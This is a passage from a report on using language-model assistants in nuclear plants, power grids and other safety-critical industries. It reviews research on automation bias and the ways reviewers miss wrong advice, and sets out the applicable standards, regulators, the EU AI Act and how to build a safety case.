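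Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the other instruments contradicted them. Their overall accuracy was still higher, at about 89% compared with 84%, so an average score alone would have hidden the new errors.

The students followed the aid even though they underrated it, estimating that it was right about 82% of the time when the real figure was 94%. Too much trust in the aid therefore does not explain the result, and a banner warning that "AI can make mistakes" would probably do little to protect a plant.

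Professional pilots were susceptible to automation bias too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Check the box!* cites another flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias, so the evidence on assigned accountability is mixed. Some pilots in the first study remembered cues that had not been there, so a reviewer's sincere memory of checking something does not prove that they checked it.

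Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed events the automation didn't announce, and followed its wrong instructions, as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss events. This matters for drafting because leaving out a hazard can be more dangerous than getting a number wrong.

Process-control experiments show more clearly how checking fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnoses faults. Operators can check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. In two earlier experiments with this kind of task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not opened all the necessary readings. In their own experiments,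 Manzey and colleagues found that participants also sometimes discounted contradictory readings they had seen, or looked at the readings without taking them in. Participants who had experienced the aid failing, for example in training, relied on it less.

The kind of help an assistant gives can also affect how much harm its errors do. Manzey and colleagues cite a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which one aid identified where the ice was and another also recommended what to do. Both aids improved pilots' decisions when the advice was right and worsened them when it was wrong, but wrong advice did more damage when it included a recommendation. If an assistant such as NIVA moved from finding records to suggesting likely faults, each error could therefore become harder to catch, even if the error rate stayed the same.

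In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) let participants get used to an aid that worked perfectly and then made it fail. Wrong advice reduced the accuracy of participants' diagnoses much more than losing the aid did. This supports setting an assistant to refuse to answer when its sources are weak, provided the user has time to look elsewhere.

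There is less evidence from nuclear power. In 1991, operators at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway used a rule-based expert system on a full-scope simulator, and *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that it improved their diagnoses. *NuHF-Claw* (2026) describes a language-model agent for digital nuclear control rooms, which its developers tested on a simulator. The reported results cover how well the agent anticipates operator difficulties and holds back unsafe recommendations, but not how often operators would catch a bad recommendation that got through. No public trial seems to have measured this for licensed nuclear crews using language models.

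### When a language model gives professionals wrong advice

The closest substitute comes from medicine, where researchers have planted errors in the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received advice with errors in three of the cases, and the rest received error-free advice. About 70% of participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

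*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on breast images, with 150 assessments for correct advice and 150 for wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older mammogram experiment that shows the effect of experience but did not use a language model. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

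| Participants | What the score measures | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 AI-trained physicians | Quality of diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in half the cases) |
| Radiology residents | Correct decision on what to do next | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Correct mammogram rating | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Correct mammogram rating | 82.3% | 45.5% |

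After statistical adjustment, the two groups of physicians' scores differed by 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the groups did equally well on the others, the loss on the cases with errors may have been about 28 points. The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether physicians with the flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Stein cites a larger 2023 study with such a baseline. In that study, accurate advice from an AI model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points.

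*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a milder effect. Pathology experts first estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample and then saw an estimate from image-analysis software. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the other side of a 25% threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but this is not the rate at which experts accepted wrong advice, because the total includes assessments where the software was right.

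*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine gave online workers unfamiliar tasks. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their own jobs. People can also trust advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both US Military Academy cadets and members of the general public rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A reviewer who rejects good answers wastes a plant's time and may reintroduce an error that the assistant had avoided.

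These results apply only partly to plants. A planner can confirm a torque value by opening the right page, while a physician often has to weigh uncertain evidence. The medical trials are therefore more relevant to an assistant that diagnoses equipment than to one that finds documents. Plant reviews can also take days and involve several people, which Stein acknowledges is an advantage.

The frequency of errors differs too. In most of these studies, researchers inserted errors into 30% to 50% of the cases, but a plant would be unlikely to keep an assistant that was wrong so often. Frequent errors may make people more alert, in which case the experiments understate how likely people are to miss an error in daily use. Frequent errors also increase the average harm across all cases, so a loss of 14 or 17 points should not be applied to a plant's overall work. The evidence supports the conclusion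 that trained professionals miss some errors they could have caught, but a plant cannot infer its own rate from the medical studies.

### Workload and manual skill

An assistant can make a job easier to do but harder to supervise. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, tested 41 people, mostly master's students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Those with AI support had smaller pupils during critical alarms than those without it, which suggests a lower mental load. Heart rate, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. The study did not examine wrong advice. In related work on a simulated control room, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* reports better performance and lower workload, but warns that operators who come to depend on the guidance may understand less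 of what is happening in the plant.

People monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, according to a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. If a plant introduces an assistant that saves its engineers 20 hours a week and immediately fills those hours with other work, they are likely to check less. Too many warnings have a similar effect. *Pre-arrival OCC decision support for aircraft turnaround coordination*, a study of airline operations, recommends setting alert thresholds according to how many alerts a person can handle in a shift.

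Relying on an assistant can also gradually weaken experts' skills. Suppose each analyst on a team writes four safety evaluations a year. If an assistant drafts 90% of them instead, each analyst will write one every two and a half years on average. Newly hired analysts may never write enough of them to recognise a bad one.

We lack direct evidence of such losses among people who use language models in plants, but short experiments suggest similar effects. Manzey and colleagues found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated of three aids. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people given fluent AI assistance felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. This lends some support to Guerra and Khlaaf's objection that an engineer can approve a safety analysis without understanding it.

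Stein recommends that staff regularly do selected reviews without AI, much as pilots practise with failed automation. In the example, reserving ten evaluations a year for manual work would give each analyst one. The plant would lose some of the time saved but gain human-written documents to compare with the assistant's drafts.

### Explanations, confidence ratings and judging first

Explanations, which developers often propose as a remedy, have had disappointing results. In the 2023 clinical study that Stein cites, biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, which was not a significant improvement. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added analyses written by a language model to an AI model's predictions about people's incomes and reoffending. The analyses did not significantly change participants' accuracy or how often they followed wrong predictions.

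An explanation seems to help when it makes the answer much easier to check than to work out, a condition that *Trusting the Tool* describes in its review of earlier research. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. For the P-12 bolts, a link that opens the original torque table, with its headings and revision number visible, is therefore more useful than a paragraph about why 300 N·m is reasonable. The interface should also make rejecting an answer as easy as accepting it.

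Confidence ratings may help experts judge a model's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light confidence rating for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

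The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the traffic light and how much from the benchmark figure. It also tested medical cases in which other models could recognise the inserted errors. If a plant gives all four models the same superseded manual, they may agree on the wrong torque, 360 N·m, and the light will be green. A reviewer could then check the answer less carefully than with no light.

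Another remedy is to ask reviewers for their own judgement before they see the assistant's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, and Stein recommends it for AI-generated conclusions that matter to safety. The order is not decisive in every setting. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which physicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, although neither arrangement was shown to beat the AI alone. <br>

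In the pathology study, experts gave up a correct judgement in 38 cases even though they had made their own estimates first. A plant can prevent a reviewer from quietly switching by recording the first judgement and sending any disagreement to a third person. This takes little effort for a single number, but for a long report it is practical only for the main conclusions.

### Verification by someone other than the author

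Nuclear engineering already has a model for this. Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations requires someone other than the original designer to verify a safety-related design, though that person may belong to the same organisation. The verifier can review the design, redo the calculation with an alternative or simpler method, or run a test programme.

An engineer who chooses the assistant's source documents, writes the prompt and edits the draft has shaped the result, and so counts as its author under the rule. That engineer's review is useful, but it is not independent verification. A second engineer's review is more independent, though reading the finished draft can still influence that engineer's judgement. Repeating the critical calculation from the source documents gives the most independent check.

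For the Idaho leak limit, the verifier would receive the design document and be asked what leak rate the containment test may allow. The verifier would write down 5,500 cubic centimetres per second before opening the draft, which gives 10,500. The mismatch would then be obvious, even if nothing in the draft looked suspicious. But if the design document itself contained the wrong limit, both figures would agree and the method would fail. To catch that error, someone would have to derive the limit again from the accident analysis.

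Verifying every answer in full would cancel much of the assistant's benefit. At half an hour each, 1,000 answers would take 500 hours. If 40 of them set a limit, a test interval or an isolation step for safety equipment, verifying only those would take 20 hours. Plant staff have to choose the 40 by how serious an error would be, using rules they wrote beforehand. If the assistant chooses them, any answer it misclassifies as minor will go unverified.

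The plant can measure how well its ordinary reviewers catch errors by inserting some into the items they review without telling them which ones. Stein recommends such blind tests and suggests tracking the results over time, along with how often reviewers accept or change the assistant's output. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 inserted errors, the catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If they catch 90 of 100, the interval narrows to about 82% to 95%.

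The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real ones, including missing steps and citations to real but superseded documents, or the measured detection rate will be too high. They should also be infrequent, because reviewers who encounter one every hour will be more alert than usual. Someone outside the review team must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that the reviewers missed before the document leaves review.

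## Standards, regulators and laws

Demands on an assistant come in four kinds, and a plant needs to know which kind it faces. For example, a US nuclear plant must have someone other than the designer verify a safety-related design, because Appendix B is part of federal regulations, but it can ignore Stein's advice to insert deliberate errors into the work that reviewers check, because nobody has made that a requirement.

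| Kind | Whom it binds | Example | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Everyone within its scope | The EU AI Act | Fines or orders |
| Condition set by a safety regulator | The holder of a licence or permit | A British nuclear site licence | Enforcement, and in the worst case a shutdown |
| Technical standard | Nobody, until a law, licence or contract adopts it | IEC 61508 | A lost certificate or contract |
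| Advice | Nobody | Guidance from cybersecurity agencies | No direct penalty, but awkward questions after an accident |

The title of a text doesn't always show whether it is legally binding. The "reliability standards" for the North American grid are enforceable law in the United States, while an ISO standard is not binding on its own. A contract can also make a voluntary text binding, as when an offshore operator writes a recommended practice into a purchase contract with a supplier.

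### IEC 61508 and language models

IEC 61508 requires the developer of a safety function to analyse the hazards, assign a safety integrity level, write exact requirements for the software, and then build and test the software with techniques that suit the level. Regulators and customers often expect companies to follow the standard. It does not apply to an assistant that only advises, provided the assistant has no safety function and the plant's operator does not count on it to reduce risk.

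Many of the techniques are poorly suited to a language model inside a safety function. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, assesses each one. The last column below applies its assessments to language models.

| Technique in IEC 61508 | Assessment for AI in TR 5469 | Difficulty with a language model |
|---|---|---|
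| Tracing each safety requirement into the software | Sometimes difficult, because nobody can define every case, such as every kind of pedestrian | Nobody can list every question an engineer might ask |
| Coding standards | Workable for supporting libraries, very difficult for the model | Billions of weights contain no lines of code to inspect |
| Stateless design, in which earlier inputs leave no trace | Not appropriate | Earlier turns of a conversation affect later answers |
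| Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification | Hardly possible for a whole AI system | There is no complete specification to prove anything against |
| Probabilistic testing | Applicable, given a target probability and a defined test set | Experts have to grade thousands of answers |

Of the methods in IEC 61508, testing transfers best to language models, but the standard treats it as one source of evidence among several. A developer who can use little else has to rely on long runs of test questions without a failure, and those questions may not match real use.

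IEC 61508 does not recommend using AI to correct faults in a system at safety integrity level 2 or above, but a developer may still do so after justifying it to the assessor. Some authors treat the standard as a near-ban on AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that it does not recommend AI at these levels, although the table row it cites covers only "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to ISO/IEC (2024), that row is under review for future editions.

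The same paper describes the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, as allowing AI because the standard never mentions it. This permission is limited, since the developer of a braking system still has to specify and verify its software.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 also offers a way to classify AI by its distance from a safety function. It describes methods and risks but sets no requirements to comply with. It is still useful for deciding how much evidence to ask for. The plant examples in this table are invented.

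| Usage level | Where the AI sits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety system, with automated decisions possible | A model decides when to close the feed valve |
| A2 | Inside a safety system, without automated decisions | A model looks for faults in the shutdown system's sensors |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety system whose function can decide automatically | An assistant drafts the logic that closes the valve |
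| B2 | Used only to develop a safety system whose function cannot decide automatically | An assistant drafts the software for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An assistant's advice changes how often the pressure reaches its limit |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | An assistant summarises canteen invoices on a separate network |

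Level B covers some drafting assistants that plant staff might think of as office software. For example, an engineer who has an assistant write the requirements for a new shutdown system is using AI to develop a safety function, even if the finished system contains no AI.

A second scale describes the technology. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI using existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards are only partly sufficient, but additional methods can cover the rest. In Class III, no known methods are adequate. ISO/IEC expects deep-learning models to fall mostly into Classes II and III. A general-purpose language model that a plant rents from a supplier looks like Class III, because the plant cannot fully specify its behaviour or inspect its training.

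For Class III technology, TR 5469 offers no adequate set of methods at any level from A1 to C. At level D, ordinary risk reduction is enough for every class. Suppliers and plant operators therefore have a strong incentive to claim level D, and such claims deserve close scrutiny.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) makes such a claim. It describes a predictive model, not a language model, that shows operators how leaking hydrogen may spread. The developers place the model at level D because an independent emergency shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function.

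That separation keeps the AI from disabling the shutdown system, but operators can still act on a wrong prediction. Suppose hydrogen reaches the shutdown threshold once a year, and the shutdown fails on 1 demand in 200. If a falsely reassuring display leads operators to ventilate too late, so that hydrogen reaches the threshold four times a year, the expected interval between unprotected leaks falls from 200 years to 50, even though the shutdown system is as reliable as before. TR 5469 gives a change in the demand on a safety system as its example of level C, so the hydrogen display arguably belongs there.

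At level C, the developer must finish training the model before use, but at level D the model may keep learning in service. The hydrogen paper describes this as an advantage in complex environments.

By the same reasoning, a search assistant that can put a wrong test interval into a maintenance schedule is at level C. To argue for level D, the plant would have to show that its controls stop such an error, for example because the scheduling software accepts intervals only from an approved list.

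ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that human supervision sometimes fails to reduce a risk enough and can introduce new ones. It gives the example of a driver who does not know about black ice and takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious. TR 5469 suggests giving the supervisor a simulation of what each decision would do, much as the grid prototypes do for line outages.

A successor that sets requirements, TS 22440, is in development. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover AI used in safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI used to develop either. Engineers would apply it together with the existing safety standards. Part 3, a collection of examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian listing of ISO/IEC's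 *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Committee drafts can change substantially, so a supplier that advertises conformity should say which version it means.

### Certified companies and assured systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the standard that suppliers of AI products are most likely to mention to buyers. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, which covers policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and corrective action. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets these requirements.

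The certificate covers the company rather than its assistant. A supplier could have excellent procedures for recording complaints and still sell an assistant that quotes superseded manuals in 1 answer out of 50. The standard sets no limit on wrong answers, and the auditor does not test the assistant on a plant's records. The certificate does make some other evidence more believable, because a supplier that controls changes to its product is more likely to tell customers when it replaces the model. A supplier of a purely advisory assistant can be certified as easily as any other, because certification does not involve examining the assistant itself.

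DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, is a recommended practice from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment. It calls for an argument that links claims about the system to evidence and is maintained throughout the system's working life. It covers the complete system in its setting rather than the model alone. Advisory assistants fall within its scope because people who rely on bad advice are part of that setting.

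A recommended practice is voluntary and cannot provide figures that testing has not produced. But a DNV-style argument about one assistant in one use is more useful to a plant choosing between suppliers than a certificate covering the whole company.

### The US nuclear regulator

The NRC evaluates how licensees use AI in activities it already regulates, and does not regulate AI itself. A plant therefore needs no separate AI licence for a search assistant, but it remains responsible for any regulated work that uses the assistant. If a planner copies a wrong test interval from the assistant and technicians miss a required test as a result, the plant has still broken the requirement. Federal rules also require licensees and applicants to give the NRC information that is complete and accurate in all material respects. The applicant, not the software company, is therefore responsible if a licence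 application includes a leak limit that an assistant invented.

In June 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began checking whether its rules were adequate for AI. The contractor, which Nuclear Engineering International identifies as the Southwest Research Institute, examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting them. The NRC published the report in October 2024 and summarises the result as a generally sufficient framework with some areas that need clarification.

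Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that the contractor found potential gaps in 71 guides, about one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories. One category, "implied manual actions", covers guidance that assumes a person does the work. Others concern special computations, software for critical applications, periodic testing and monitoring, and start-up test programmes that may leave AI out. In a hypothetical example, a guide might tell operators to compare two readings every shift but not specify whether software may make the comparison, or how the plant would show that the software does it properly.

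"Generally sufficient" means that the rules can accommodate AI, not that any particular assistant satisfies them. Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, made this distinction in February 2025, when he told an audience that the regulations are flexible enough but that "it gets a little more nuanced" when somebody has to verify that an AI system is explainable and interpretable (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*).

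The agency's working group then considered nine ways to fill the gaps. It preferred guidance documents, including a desk guide for staff and a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI. Its least preferred options included new regulations, no change, and reliance on consensus AI standards. Dennis reports that existing standards from professional societies do not readily address the gaps. A supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore unlikely to satisfy the NRC.

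Dennis notes that, until the guidance exists, applicants and evaluators both find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. He recommends early meetings and shared drafts, which are sensible but leave a small supplier with little to design against.

By then, the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators had agreed on some high-level principles, such as attention to data, security, and human and organisational factors. Their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, sets out these principles and was published on 5 September 2024, according to the NRC. It is not binding and, Nextgov reports, includes no specific regulatory steps. Dennis advised companies to start with the safety and engineering principles they already use for nuclear plants.

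A second group, which includes France and Germany, is doing narrower but more concrete work. It is developing a method for using and evaluating language-processing software in nuclear oversight. The NRC's case study is on classifying event reports, with experts making the final judgement. Plants already use products such as CAP AI for their side of this job. The group's work could produce useful test methods, but it does not amount to approval of any product.

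In September 2026 the NRC announced that it would rework its AI strategy. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the new version should appear within months and cover 2027 and beyond. Officials mostly described changes for the agency's own staff, such as less administrative work for inspectors. Caroline Carusone, the chief AI officer, said that when licensees use AI, the agency has to understand what a system does, what evidence it supports and how it could fail. Those demands are reasonable, but the agency has not yet turned them into a rule or guide that a plant can follow.

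Searches for these documents now need to include "super intelligence" as well as "AI". An executive order of 29 September 2026 introduced "super intelligence" as the federal term for AI, and the NRC is replacing the old term throughout its communications, according to its web page *Super Intelligence*. The new term covers the same technologies, so an "SI-enabled" monitoring tool on the agency's website may be ordinary machine learning.

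### Britain and the IAEA

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation regulates mainly through the conditions attached to each nuclear site licence. No condition mentions assistants, but the conditions bind the licence holder whether or not a computer was involved in the work. Condition 12 requires suitably qualified and experienced people for work that may affect safety. Condition 28 requires regular examination, maintenance and testing of equipment that may affect safety, so a search assistant that gives a planner the wrong interval for these tasks could put the licence holder in breach of it.

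The office's safety assessment principles guide its inspectors. They are not law, but they matter because operators have to satisfy those inspectors. Operators also have a general duty to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. They can argue about how much testing an assistant needs under that duty, but it is harder to defend having no justification for the amount they choose.

The IAEA has less direct power, because its safety standards bind a country only if the country adopts them or accepts them as a condition of the agency's help. Many national regulators draw on the standards, so they still influence what a plant has to show about computer-based safety equipment. For an advisory assistant, the agency mostly offers a forum. Dennis's slides include an IAEA innovation network for operating plants, with a working group on AI, which collects experience but cannot set requirements.

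### The grid and aviation

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards that become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Several of these standards affect language-model assistants, though none is specifically for language models.

Broadly, the cybersecurity standards treat a computer as a critical cyber asset if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm the operation of the bulk grid within 15 minutes. Redundant equipment is disregarded, so having a backup does not exempt a tool. An assistant that finds maintenance procedures for next month's work would normally not qualify, but one that tells a dispatcher which overloaded line to deal with now could, and would then need controls on access, changes and connections.

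Other NERC rules protect information about these systems, which matters if the assistant sends retrieved passages to a cloud service. NERC also requires certified operators in the control room. A dispatcher who follows bad advice from the assistant is still the certified operator, but the rules contain little about how often that advice may be wrong.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it works with people: Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 works with a person as part of a team, and Level 3 covers advanced automation. Support for a pilot's decision falls under Level 1, whereas IEC 61508 would not cover the same support if the designer gave it no safety function.

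EASA's published guidance on these levels covers machine learning for defined tasks, so it does not give a ready method for a general-purpose language model. It was still guidance in November 2025, when the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications. None of it binds energy companies, but they could borrow the idea that advice needs its own evidence, graded by how much the person depends on the advice.

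### What nine security agencies advise

On 3 December 2025, cybersecurity and security agencies from seven countries issued guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). The American agencies were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the National Security Agency. The others were one agency each from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

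The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and that it can fabricate plausible information that misleads the operator.

Whether this applies to an assistant that only advises depends on how one reads "make". On a narrow reading it does not, because the operator decides. But the danger of misleading an operator arises only when an operator is using the advice, so the agencies' reasoning covers advice too. A dispatcher who approves 40 suggestions an hour without checking any of them has in practice left the decisions to the software.

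The guidance places language models mainly on the business networks, Purdue Levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the plant. It places predictive models at Levels 0 to 3. Where data have to leave the plant, CISA and its partners prefer designs that push the data out, so that the AI needs no permanent connection inwards. They also advise operators to:

- keep a person involved in decisions, and be cautious with AI that acts directly on control, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it;
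- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual work;
- get contracts that let the operator switch AI features off and that oblige the supplier to report signs of improper advice;
- train staff to check AI output against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor.

All of this is voluntary, according to the disclaimer, and not all of the document's examples are good templates. A fictional assessment of AI that predicts generator failures lists only the risk that staff might replace equipment too early. It omits the risk that the software might report a failing generator as healthy, so a plant that copied the form would overlook missed failures.

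The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards are mostly meant for office IT. Their advice is better on connections and access than on how to measure wrong answers.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law for providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and for deployers, who use them at work. It also applies to providers outside the EU that sell into the EU. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

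Under that wording, an AI system falls into this category only if the infrastructure is on the list and the AI is a safety component. An assistant at an ordinary chemical plant is therefore excluded, though a separate route covers AI in certain regulated products. An assistant used at a power company is also excluded unless it is a safety component.

The Act as adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. This is wider than the safety function of IEC 61508, because the second half of the definition depends on the result of failure rather than the component's purpose. An explanatory recital narrows the definition by describing safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, such as systems for monitoring water pressure or for controlling fire alarms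 in data centres.

A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider has to document why it thinks so.

For a high-risk system, the provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The process must address foreseeable misuse and include testing against measures and probability thresholds that the provider set in advance. The system must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which the instructions must state. The Act gives no figure for this level. A single accuracy score can hide serious errors, so the buyer still has to ask about those separately.

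The provider must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The Act specifically requires these people to remain aware of automation bias, but that is a modest safeguard, because trained people in the experiments still missed what the machine had missed. Deployers must monitor the system in use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

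The provider of a system in the critical-infrastructure category assesses its own conformity and does not need approval from an outside body. It keeps the technical file and is accountable to the authorities if the assessment is wrong. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A plant that buys an assistant now will probably still be using it then, so it has reason to ask for the test results and technical documents in the purchase contract. Systems on the market before the duties begin are generally covered only after a significant change in design. This exemption is risky to rely on for language models, because the supplier may replace the model every few months.

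### Three assistants put to the test

Suppose a European electricity transmission company uses three assistants. The classifications below apply the 2024 definition of a safety component. They are arguments rather than rulings, and a company would have to check them against the amended Act and any official guidance.

**Procedure search.** This assistant finds and cites maintenance procedures. A planner puts the relevant steps into a work package, and a second person checks it. The assistant performs no safety function, so the first half of the definition does not apply. Read literally, the second half could apply, because a technician may be hurt if the assistant returns a superseded isolation procedure. But the planner, the checker and the technician's own test for voltage could each catch the error first, so it is hard to call the assistant a system that directly protects anyone. It is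 probably not high-risk. If an authority disagreed, the provider could still argue that the assistant only prepares material for a person's assessment.

The supplier can weaken that position through its advertising, because under the Act a system's intended purpose includes what the provider writes in sales material. A supplier that promises "safe isolation every time" in a brochure makes its search tool sound very much like a safety component.

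Suppose that after a storm, 400 alarms reach a control room in ten minutes, and an assistant summarizes them in 15 lines. If ten of the alarms are critical and the assistant has a 2% chance of omitting each one, independently, the chance that it omits at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

How much that matters depends on what else is on the screen. If the full alarm list stays visible, critical alarms keep their own colour and sound, and protective relays disconnect faulty equipment automatically, then an omission mostly causes delay, and the company could argue that the summary is a convenience. If the summary replaces the list, operators depend on it to learn of danger, and it is close to the monitoring systems in the recital. The exemption for preparatory work would also fit poorly, because choosing which 15 lines an operator sees strongly influences what the operator does next.

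I would not base a classification on the fact that operators can press a button to open the alarm list. In a storm, they will use whatever is in front of them. If a company cannot show that its operators still look at the critical alarms, it should treat the assistant as high-risk.

**Switching advice.** The third assistant proposes the order in which a dispatcher opens switches and applies earth connections before a crew works on a line. The dispatcher approves each step. If the assistant omits an earth connection and the dispatcher does not notice, the crew may touch a conductor that becomes live.

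The assistant is probably high-risk under the Act if its advice includes isolation or earthing, even though a person decides, interlocks block some wrong steps, and the crew tests the line before touching it. These protections are real and could support a lower classification for an assistant that only suggests the cheapest order of otherwise safe steps, but they do not justify one in general. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the presence of a person cannot by itself mean that a system is not high-risk. The company can also hardly claim that an assistant has no material influence when its whole purpose is to influence the dispatcher's next action.

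| Assistant | High-risk under the EU AI Act? | Inside NERC's 15-minute test, if used on the US bulk grid? | Usage level in TR 5469 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure search | Probably not | Normally no | C, or D if controls stop errors from reaching safety equipment |
| Alarm summary | Uncertain; likely if operators depend on it | Likely if operators depend on it for urgent action | C |
| Switching advice | Probably, if it covers isolation or earthing | Probably, for switching in real time | C, or A if the assistant becomes part of the safety system |

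The nine agencies' non-binding advice is strictest on the third assistant. Where to earth a line is a safety decision, and a dispatcher who cannot independently check the proposal is only passing it on. The company could instead have conventional switching software generate and check the sequence, and use the language model only to explain it. That would prevent the model from making the most dangerous error, but it would not settle the legal classification, because a wrong explanation can still persuade a dispatcher to skip a step.

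A company can also take on more duties than it meant to. If its dispatchers start using a general-purpose chatbot for switching advice and the company adopts that as an intended use, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then be responsible for the risk management, accuracy figures and technical file for a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

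## A safety case for one assistant, worked through

A company can test its assistant, train its reviewers and follow the applicable rules, and still not know whether these measures are enough for a particular job. A safety case sets out the reasoning for deciding whether they are, so that other people can check it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment.

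Suppose the claim is that technicians can use an assistant to find the right maintenance procedure. Test results are evidence for the claim, and the argument explains why they support it, for instance because the test questions came from the technicians' own logs. The argument depends on assumptions, such as next year's questions resembling this year's. A good case also records the doubts that could defeat it. For example, if the company installs a new type of compressor and nobody adds its manual to the collection, the old test results no longer support the claim.

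### From Windscale to offshore gas

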